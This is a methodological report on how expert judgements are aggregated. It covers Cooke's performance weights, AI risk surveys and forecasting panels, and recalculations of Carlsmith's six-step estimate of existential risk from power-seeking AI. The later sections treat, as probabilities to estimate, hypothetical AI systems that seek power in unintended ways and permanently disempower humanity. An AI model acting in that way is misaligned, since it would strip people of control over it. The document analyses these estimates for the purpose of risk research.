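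The cut-off can leave one expert with all the weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a study for a property investment firm in which one portfolio manager scored 0.33 for calibration and 0.86 for information, giving a product of 0.28. The other four experts got no weight. In 15 of the 45 studies it reviews, a single expert determined the whole result.

### Open data without attributed answers

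Cooke set four conditions for any scientific use of expert judgement. The most important for this report is that reviewers can see all the processing tools and data, including the experts' names and answers, and that competent reviewers can reproduce the results. Analysts must also check the experts' numbers against measurements, use a method that encourages honest answers, and avoid judging the experts before processing their results.

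These conditions serve what Cooke calls rational consensus, in which the people who commission a study agree on the method before they know the result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method failed to meet a necessary condition, which would be hard to do without the data.

In practice, Cooke and his colleagues do not quite meet the first condition. They publish the experts' names and qualifications and, separately, the answers, but do not publish who gave which answer. They always record the experts' reasoning but only sometimes publish it. The client owns the data and can ask who gave a strange answer, although Cooke and Goossens advise clients to consider first whether they want to know.

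Keeping each expert's answers together under an anonymous label protects experts from being embarrassed by a bad score and barely limits re-analysis. An outsider can still calculate the scores, remove an expert or change the weights. But if one anonymous expert has all the weight, an outsider can't check whether that person had a conflict of interest. The NRC's guidance on nuclear waste avoids this problem by requiring experts who are willing to have their judgements attributed to them.

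### What the database holds

The 2008 collection covered 45 panels with 521 experts, who gave about 67,000 probability distributions on subjects from volcanoes and dams to nuclear safety and banking. Each panel had 4 to 77 members and answered 5 to 55 seed questions. Researchers could obtain the anonymized data from Cooke. A newer collection covers 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Its studies are more uniform in design and better documented.

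Anyone can now download the newer collection from Cooke's website, *Welcome to the Personal Website of Roger M Cooke*, as Excel or plain-text files. The site also offers EXCALIBUR, the program analysts normally use for the calculations, and a Python version called ANDURYL. With the experts' answers, the true values and the software, an outsider can rerun the weighting or try a different rule.

### The dispute over performance weights

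In 27 of the original 45 studies, Cooke's weights gave a better combined score than both equal weights and the best single expert. Equal weights came first in only one. However, the analysts scored the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the combined score, calibration multiplied by information, was also Cooke's weighting formula, which may have favoured his method.

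Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested Cooke's weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and applied them to the removed question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time. Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct.

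He did object to the design. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads by the same amount, so the combination does worse on every toss removed. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies.

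In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) instead took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions. He set the weights on one half of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. His weights won 20 of the 26 runs. He put the probability of 20 or more wins by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The correct figure is 0.0047. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, and readers can find it because he printed the score from every run.

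*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes tests of the weights by three other groups and adds a larger test. For every study, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all the ways of dividing the questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to 49 studies.

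| Re-analysis | Test | Studies | Result for Cooke's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Leave out one seed question at a time | 14 | Better in 9 |
| Cooke | Set weights on one half, test on the other | 13 | Better in 20 of 26 runs |
| Lin and Cheng | Leave out one at a time | 28, then 40 | Better at first, then no significant difference |
| Flandoli and colleagues | Hold back 30% of the questions, or at least 8 | 5 | Generally better calibrated |
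| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | 62 | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | Hold back 20% | 33 | Better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | Hold back 20% | 49 | Better in 42 |

These counts overlap because several groups used the same studies. The evidence still favours Cooke's weights on his combined score, although not in every study. In one study from San Diego, his weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them.

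The combined score also obscures a trade-off between calibration and narrow ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43 for Cooke's weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke's weights had the higher combined score because they produced much narrower ranges. Somebody choosing between two similarly reliable forecasts would want the narrower one, but a regulator who mostly fears missing an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights. The tests are also quite weak for any single study, since holding back 20% of ten questions leaves only two to test the weights on.

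Sharing the data was not enough to make the re-analyses comparable. Colson and Cooke found that Lin and Cheng's scores differed widely from the published ones. They also found that Flandoli and colleagues, who had rewritten the method in another programming language, got results that disagreed with EXCALIBUR's. Researchers found some errors in Eggstaff's program when they compared it with EXCALIBUR after publication. The corrected version matches EXCALIBUR exactly, though both programs could still share a flaw in the method.

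### Luck and dependent questions

Cooke and colleagues tested whether a panel's best expert had just been lucky with the seed questions. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members a thousand times. If the experts differed only by chance, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

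In the most recent re-analysis, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) questions the calibration score itself. Its formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, but they often aren't. In the property study, for instance, the 16 seed questions asked for office rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters. One unexpected turn in the market could have made an otherwise sound expert wrong on most of them.

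In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts failed a test that should have rejected only 5%. He also recalculated the weights in 45 real studies, treating the seed questions as equivalent to only 50% to 80% as many independent questions. Depending on the percentage he used, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. His results show that an individual expert's low score may be undeserved, but they don't settle whether Cooke's weights perform better than equal weights.

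Researchers have also used the same data for a simpler choice, between averaging experts' probabilities and averaging their three numbers. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. In 18 of 33 studies, a combination made this way failed a calibration test at the 5% level. For the Salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but averaging their whole distributions gave a median close to the true value of 200.

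Across 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.65 times the error from a performance-weighted combination of distributions. The weighted combination therefore typically reduced error by 39%, not by 65% as they state.

### Seed questions for AI risk

*SEJ applications* (2022), Cooke's list of publications that use the method, has one entry under information security and no heading for AI. The list ends in August 2022, so it would not include any later AI risk study that used seed questions. Equal weights, which SaferAI's cyber risk method uses, are a reasonable default when nobody has measured the experts' accuracy, but about three-quarters of the 530 experts in the newer collection failed a calibration test at the 5% level. AI specialists may do better, but there is no obvious reason to assume so.

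Good seed questions have to draw on the same knowledge as the real ones. General-knowledge questions don't work, because performance on them does not predict performance in an expert's own field. Questions from the right field can also be unsuitable. In a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers were quite random.

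An unprecedented event doesn't always rule out seed questions. Britain had never left the European Union, but the facilitator for *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) based seed questions on past changes in food prices. For AI-assisted cybercrime, researchers could base some questions on incident counts or the unpublished results of uplift studies, and score language models on the same questions. It is much harder to think of a measured quantity that would test someone's judgement about losing control of an AI system.

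AI questions would probably also have the dependence that Calleo describes. An expert who underestimated general progress in AI might give answers that are too low on every benchmark question, and the score would count one mistake many times. Ten or twenty seed questions also cannot show whether an expert who gives a catastrophe a probability of one in 10,000 should have said one in 1,000.

If analysts can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them to give up on rational consensus and choose a more modest aim, such as a census of what experts believe.

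## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI risk: releasing individual answers

Most surveys about AI risk record what respondents believe. The organisers usually don't score anyone's accuracy, and they weight every answer equally, so a headline percentage may depend on a few extreme answers, the formula used to combine all the answers, or the wording of the question.

### What four projects asked and released

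AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

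The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to all the anonymized answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used these answers to compare the spread of opinion among researchers with that among language models. For the 1,321 researchers who got the version of the question used in this comparison, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

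AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the same extinction question was now 10%.

The median had doubled, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. Across all three versions of the question in the fourth wave, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If 2% of respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

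The same figure shows how sensitive the newer result is to missing respondents. In AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, considers a pessimistic case for 2023. If the least concerned 5% of respondents had dropped out before the end and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%. In the fourth wave, losing the least concerned 5% would be enough to hide a true median below 10%.

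In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were either subject experts or superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions). They gave probabilities of catastrophes by set dates, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another in writing. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A commenter on the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* noted that a few participants had put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly 0, so at least some individual forecasts have reached outsiders.

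The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, then measures their accuracy over time. This allows some validation, but it will be a long time before anyone can validate the answers to a question the institute asked in spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

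*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports LEAP's headline finding that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. It also reports wide disagreement. For the chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Quartiles like these cover one question at a time, so they don't show whether the experts who expect rapid progress in mathematics are also the ones who fear a catastrophe.

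The fourth project is a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to divide probability among five severity levels for each of 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

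Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public, but also that they report the experts' contributions only in aggregate, so it is unclear whether the public files link each expert's answers across the 24 risks. A recalculation like the three-expert example in the first section would require those links.

The individual answers would also show how many people rated each risk. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which suggests that far fewer than 272 people rated it. If the team calculated the interval in the usual way from 272 answers, the answers must have had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, so nearly everyone would have said either 0% or 100%. If the answers were as spread out as those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the standard deviation was 23 points, the interval would correspond to about 90 people.

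| Project | Sample | Headline estimate | Individual answers | Reasons and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Median 5% for extinction or similar | Public, anonymized | Some free-text questions; code public since 2024 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Median 10% for the same question | Release unconfirmed | Release unconfirmed |
| Tournament, 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 | Outsiders have cited some | Report quotes arguments; code unconfirmed |
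| LEAP | More than 300 experts | A "technology of the century" by 2040 | Quartiles reported; full release unconfirmed | Release unconfirmed |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more for catastrophe in five years | Data declared public; linked answers unconfirmed | Supplement quotes reasons; data statement doesn't mention code |

### From three answers to one curve

For its best-known result, AI Impacts asked some respondents in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers to find out how much these dates depended on the analysis.

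Adamczewski first had to make the analysis repeatable. The answers were public, but the original calculations were spread across notebooks (files that mix code with its output), and parts of them had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. He wrote a new program with automated tests and released it with the data. Using the earlier method, he got the published date for tasks, but 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.

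Each respondent supplied three points. Half gave the number of years until the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for questions about occupations. To combine these answers, analysts need each person's probability for every year, so they draw a curve through or near the three points.

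Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can match any two of the points but usually not all three. They chose the curve that minimized the sum of the squared errors,

Σ (p_i − q_i)²,

where p_i is the respondent's probability at point i and q_i is the curve's. In one case, a respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, and the curve made it 99.98% likely. The respondent had left a one-in-ten chance that it would take longer, and the curve left one in 5,000. Yet the squared error is almost the same as for a curve that turns 50% into 60%.

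Adamczewski argued for a different measure, the log loss:

−Σ [p_i ln q_i + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − q_i)].

By this measure, the penalty for turning 90% into 99.98% is about 26 times the penalty for turning 50% into 60%. He also tried curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change moved the combined result much, even though the old method had fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. Most of the old fits were acceptable, but an analyst could only have learned that the bad ones hardly mattered by trying the alternatives.

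His exact curves come from his own proprietary software, which works through a paid service. He stored the service's output with the code, so anyone can rerun his analysis for free. Outsiders can check that the curves pass through the answers, but they can't inspect the method that draws the curves, and they need the service to apply it to new answers.

The next step, combining the curves, matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95% for an early year. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. If they give 20%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% for a later year, the mean is 81% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the group look more certain about the date. Adamczewski found this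 pattern for every milestone he plotted.

Other formulas failed on the actual answers. Averaging years instead of probabilities does not work because a few people gave enormous numbers. For occupations, the mean number of years given for a 50% chance was 784,000, while the median was 70. Some specialists recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. It combines 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, where the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% forces the combined result to the same value, and many respondents gave such answers. The zeros in the tournament would cause the same problem.

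Adamczewski's last change was to pool the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. He considered them two ways of asking about the same thing.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's headline year is 26 years later than the previous one for tasks and 37 years earlier than the previous one for occupations. If he had pooled the answers but kept the mean, his 80% date would have fallen between 2110 and 2843. It came out at 2103, and the new curves made little difference, so the switch to the median must have made it earlier. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement.

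He published one combined date because readers were already choosing a single number, the earlier one. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. But AI Impacts never asked anyone the question that the combined date, 2073, answers, and that date hides a gap of more than 60 years between the answers to two nearly identical questions. Printing both dates together seems safer.

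His proposal to show the range of opinion is easier to accept. The narrow 95% band in the earlier charts showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but some readers may have taken it for the range of the researchers' views. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts assigned the versions of its questions at random, so large differences between the groups must come from the questions and not from who answered them. Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 answers give these medians:

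| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Tasks, asked for a number of years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| Tasks, asked for a probability | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Occupations, asked for a number of years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| Occupations, asked for a probability | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For a date 20 years ahead, the median researcher's probability is 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. Someone who put one of these numbers into a risk model without knowing the question's wording could be wrong by a factor of 25, a bigger error than most choices of formula would cause. The gap persisted in the fourth wave. Portfolio reports that the dates for a 50% probability were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and that AI Impacts did not know why they were so far apart.

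Part of the reason may be the text around each question. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for several specific ones, which may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate. Repeating the survey therefore requires the order of the questions as well as their text. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes the full list of questions for that year, but the exported file is missing the page breaks and the routes respondents took. For 2023, AI Impacts published a map of the routes and the number of people who got each question.

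The questions about extinction varied less. One version had no time limit, another covered the next hundred years, and a third covered extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. The third probability should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more whichever version is used. That is a fair reading, but an analyst who needs one number for a calculation still has to choose between 5% and 10%.

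In the Delphi study, the definition of a catastrophe causes a similar problem. An outcome counts if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The first two thresholds equate each death with $100,000, while US agencies value preventing a death at over $10 million. An expert thinking about money could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on different harms. In their summary of the scale, the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. A reader who saw only the 21.5% could not notice either problem.

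### What anonymity protects and what it costs

Organisers promise confidentiality because some people would otherwise refuse to answer or would give a less controversial estimate. An employee of an AI company who thinks the technology has a 30% chance of killing everyone may not want their employer or a journalist to know. In a Delphi study, anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

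Saeri and colleagues also argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of the experts' commercial or political interests. This is doubtful because anonymity, though it may protect experts from pressure, doesn't remove their own interests. Aggregate reporting also prevents readers from checking whether experts who work for developers gave lower estimates than the rest.

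Deleting names may not be enough to keep respondents anonymous. Suppose the file for a panel of 272 people lists six types of job, five types of employer and ten countries, which makes 300 possible combinations. Even if every combination were equally likely, about 40% of the panellists would be the only person with theirs. Anyone who knew that the panel's one Danish insurance lawyer had taken part could find that person's row and read all 24 answers. With 2,778 respondents, almost nobody would have a unique combination under the same assumption, though real samples always contain some people with unusual ones.

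Answers are also easier to trace to individuals when outsiders know who took part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, most of whom did not respond, so even a row that perfectly fits one researcher may belong to another. Saeri and colleagues thank many of their panellists by name and list many others as authors. Like Cooke's practice of publishing experts' names without linking them to answers, this gives panellists credit and lets readers judge the panel's expertise. But it also gives anyone trying to identify a row a list of candidates.

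Answers can identify a respondent even without a name attached. If an expert has said in a published interview that the risk of extinction is 37%, and only one row of the released data contains that figure, the rest of the row is no longer anonymous. Written reasons are even riskier, because people mention their own projects and have recognizable writing styles. Linking each person's answers in the release makes both problems worse, but re-analysis often depends on those links.

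Organisers can remove fields or make them less detailed, though this limits some outside checks. With three types of job, two types of employer and three regions, the panel of 272 would have 18 groups averaging 15 people. But if "industry" covered both AI developers and other technology companies, an analyst could no longer separate their employees.

AI Impacts' defence of its own survey depends on such fields. Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to respond, so AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median of 5%. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction. An outsider needs gender, place of study and earlier interest in the subject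 beside each answer to repeat these checks or reweight the results, but gender and place of study are also among the easiest facts to look up about a researcher.

Rounding the answers would protect people who gave unusual numbers, but it can erase the disagreement the survey was meant to measure. If the tournament's organisers had released only bands such as "below 1%", the median superforecaster's 0.38% would look the same as an answer of exactly 0. An analyst who pools answers using the geometric mean of odds needs to tell the two apart, because a single 0 makes the pooled estimate zero.

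## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of existential risk and its recalculations

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the existential risk from AI at 5%. He reached this figure in six steps that readers can follow and dispute, whereas survey respondents can give a figure without explaining how they reached it. Other people have since put their own numbers into his steps, sampled from those numbers and built the steps into software.

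### Six premises and their product

By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers only one route to it, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Each premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what power over people would gain them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
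2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage altogether.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
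6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

| | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
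| Product | 5.1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

The running product of Carlsmith's six probabilities falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. He called the result highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He does not seem to have published new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. Raising either the third or the fifth from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the product above 10%.

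Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the report and give their own probabilities. It published twelve reviews, two of them anonymous, and a spreadsheet of each reviewer's numbers. Another reviewer, an economist, declined to make their review public. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) reproduces the instructions, which told reviewers to email any private comments to the organiser separately. The public forms may therefore omit some of the reviewers' views.

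The published totals range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, and Nate Soares, who thinks it is extremely difficult to align AI with human aims, gave the highest. Because the spreadsheet keeps each reviewer's answers together, readers can see that Thorstad's total depends mainly on two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for each, his total would have been 0.7%.

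The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, who answered alone, then discussed them on a shared platform, and made their last revisions in May 2023. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, although their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. As in the forecasting tournament, they were less worried than many specialists, but they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, so they disagree mostly about what happens after people have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to align.

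Good Judgment's spreadsheet links to the forecasters' written reviews where available, and these revealed some misleading entries that nobody could have identified from the numbers alone. The original data listed one forecaster as giving 0.01% on several questions, but Carlsmith read the review and concluded that the correct entries were "no answer" or figures such as "less than 0.5%". Another forecaster had given two forecasts, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness.

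### How 18.7% became 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if someone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that the risk from out-of-control AGI was more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

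Froolow searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step between the present and a catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put other numbers into it. Unlike Carlsmith's model, the Future Fund's question had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. Froolow therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise, added a question to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse, and surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, where people often discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

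| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
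| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The next stage used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of whether humans are alone in the galaxy. Froolow's spreadsheet drew one answer for each step at random from the whole pool, regardless of who had given it, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The mean product was 9.65%, but about 51% of the products were below 3%, so the median was just under 3%.

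The median was so far below the mean because the six answers are multiplied together, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it to 1.3%. Each run had six chances to draw a low answer. A small number of runs drew none and gave very high products, with about 5% of them at 50% or more, which kept the mean up.

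The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, rather than the mean or median, and it gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Froolow had also used it to average the answers in the table, where most are high, so it raised those averages. The simulated products are mostly low, so it lowered the final result. After a commenter asked for the ordinary mean of the answers at each step, Froolow found that the product of these means was 9.74%. With independent draws, the mean of the simulation should match that product apart from sampling error and missing answers, and it did. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from where Froolow applied this unusual average.

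### What the commenters could test

Several commenters objected that a risk estimate should be an arithmetic mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of disaster is 25%, and anyone betting on it should use that number, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Froolow's own results have the same problem, because the simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the true risk exceeded 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

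Froolow replied that the choice of average was a weak preference and that the distribution was the important finding. Similarly, a homeowner whose electrician was either careful or dangerously careless should find out which before deciding how much insurance to buy. This is a good reason to publish the distribution, and perhaps to spend money on finding out whether the risk is high or low, but not to replace the mean with a lower number.

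Another objection was that mixing the respondents' answers treats the steps as independent. A commenter imagined two people, one who gives 10% at all six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because almost every run then combines answers from both people. The earlier three-expert example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

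Froolow tested this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers:

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Froolow accepted that mixing different people's answers might have lowered the result by about half, but thought this tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The answers were more correlated than chance would predict, though Froolow found most of this correlation in the question about alignment. The table shows that the problem is more serious than Froolow's reply implies. When each person's answers are kept together and the results are combined with an arithmetic mean, the survey gives 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

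The estimate was also sensitive to extreme answers. When Froolow, at a commenter's suggestion, removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, roughly four at each end, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow called this an important limitation overlooked in the essay.

Nobody could test the sample in the same way, because the respondents chose to take part and there is no record of how readers who ignored the survey would have answered. Froolow expected the sample to overstate the risk, since people who visit these sites tend to worry about it. A commenter pointed to a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, in which even the lowest answer was 1.9%, but that group was self-selected too. Froolow also argued that wherever answers differ by factors of ten, most of the resulting products will be low, no matter who answers. This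 is true of the distribution's shape, but the mean still depends on who answers.

Froolow could test the objections about averages, mixing and extreme answers because Froolow had the data and was willing to run the calculations. Outsiders could download the spreadsheet, but Froolow had not yet released a table of each person's unadjusted answers, partly because some respondents wanted theirs kept private. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters are easier to check because they are public and each person's answers can be matched across the premises.

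### The argument as an interactive model

Another entrant in the same contest rebuilt the argument as a Bayesian network, so that one cause could affect several steps. For example, strong incentives could make people more likely to build an AGI and to deploy it. That model gave a risk of 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. The network deals with dependence between steps directly, but the modeller has to supply many more conditional probabilities.

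*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a version that readers can operate themselves. Its creators built it in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. A reader can:

- set each of the six probabilities with a slider;
- choose one reviewer's answers, or give the reviewers different weights;
- add uncertainty around each probability;
- decide how much to trust the six steps compared with broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology;
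- click on a variable to see its formula.

The reader can also choose a date other than 2070. This does not change the calculation, only the date the reader should have in mind when setting the sliders.

The model's creators used it to examine Froolow's result, starting from Carlsmith's 5% and gradually increasing the uncertainty around each of his six probabilities. The median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion, since greater uncertainty about independent inputs doesn't change the mean of their product.

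They also explained why the method had worked for civilisations in the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one. This depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, and adding uncertainty increases that share. The probability of a catastrophe is instead a mean over the possible levels of risk, so adding very low levels doesn't reduce it if a few high ones balance them.

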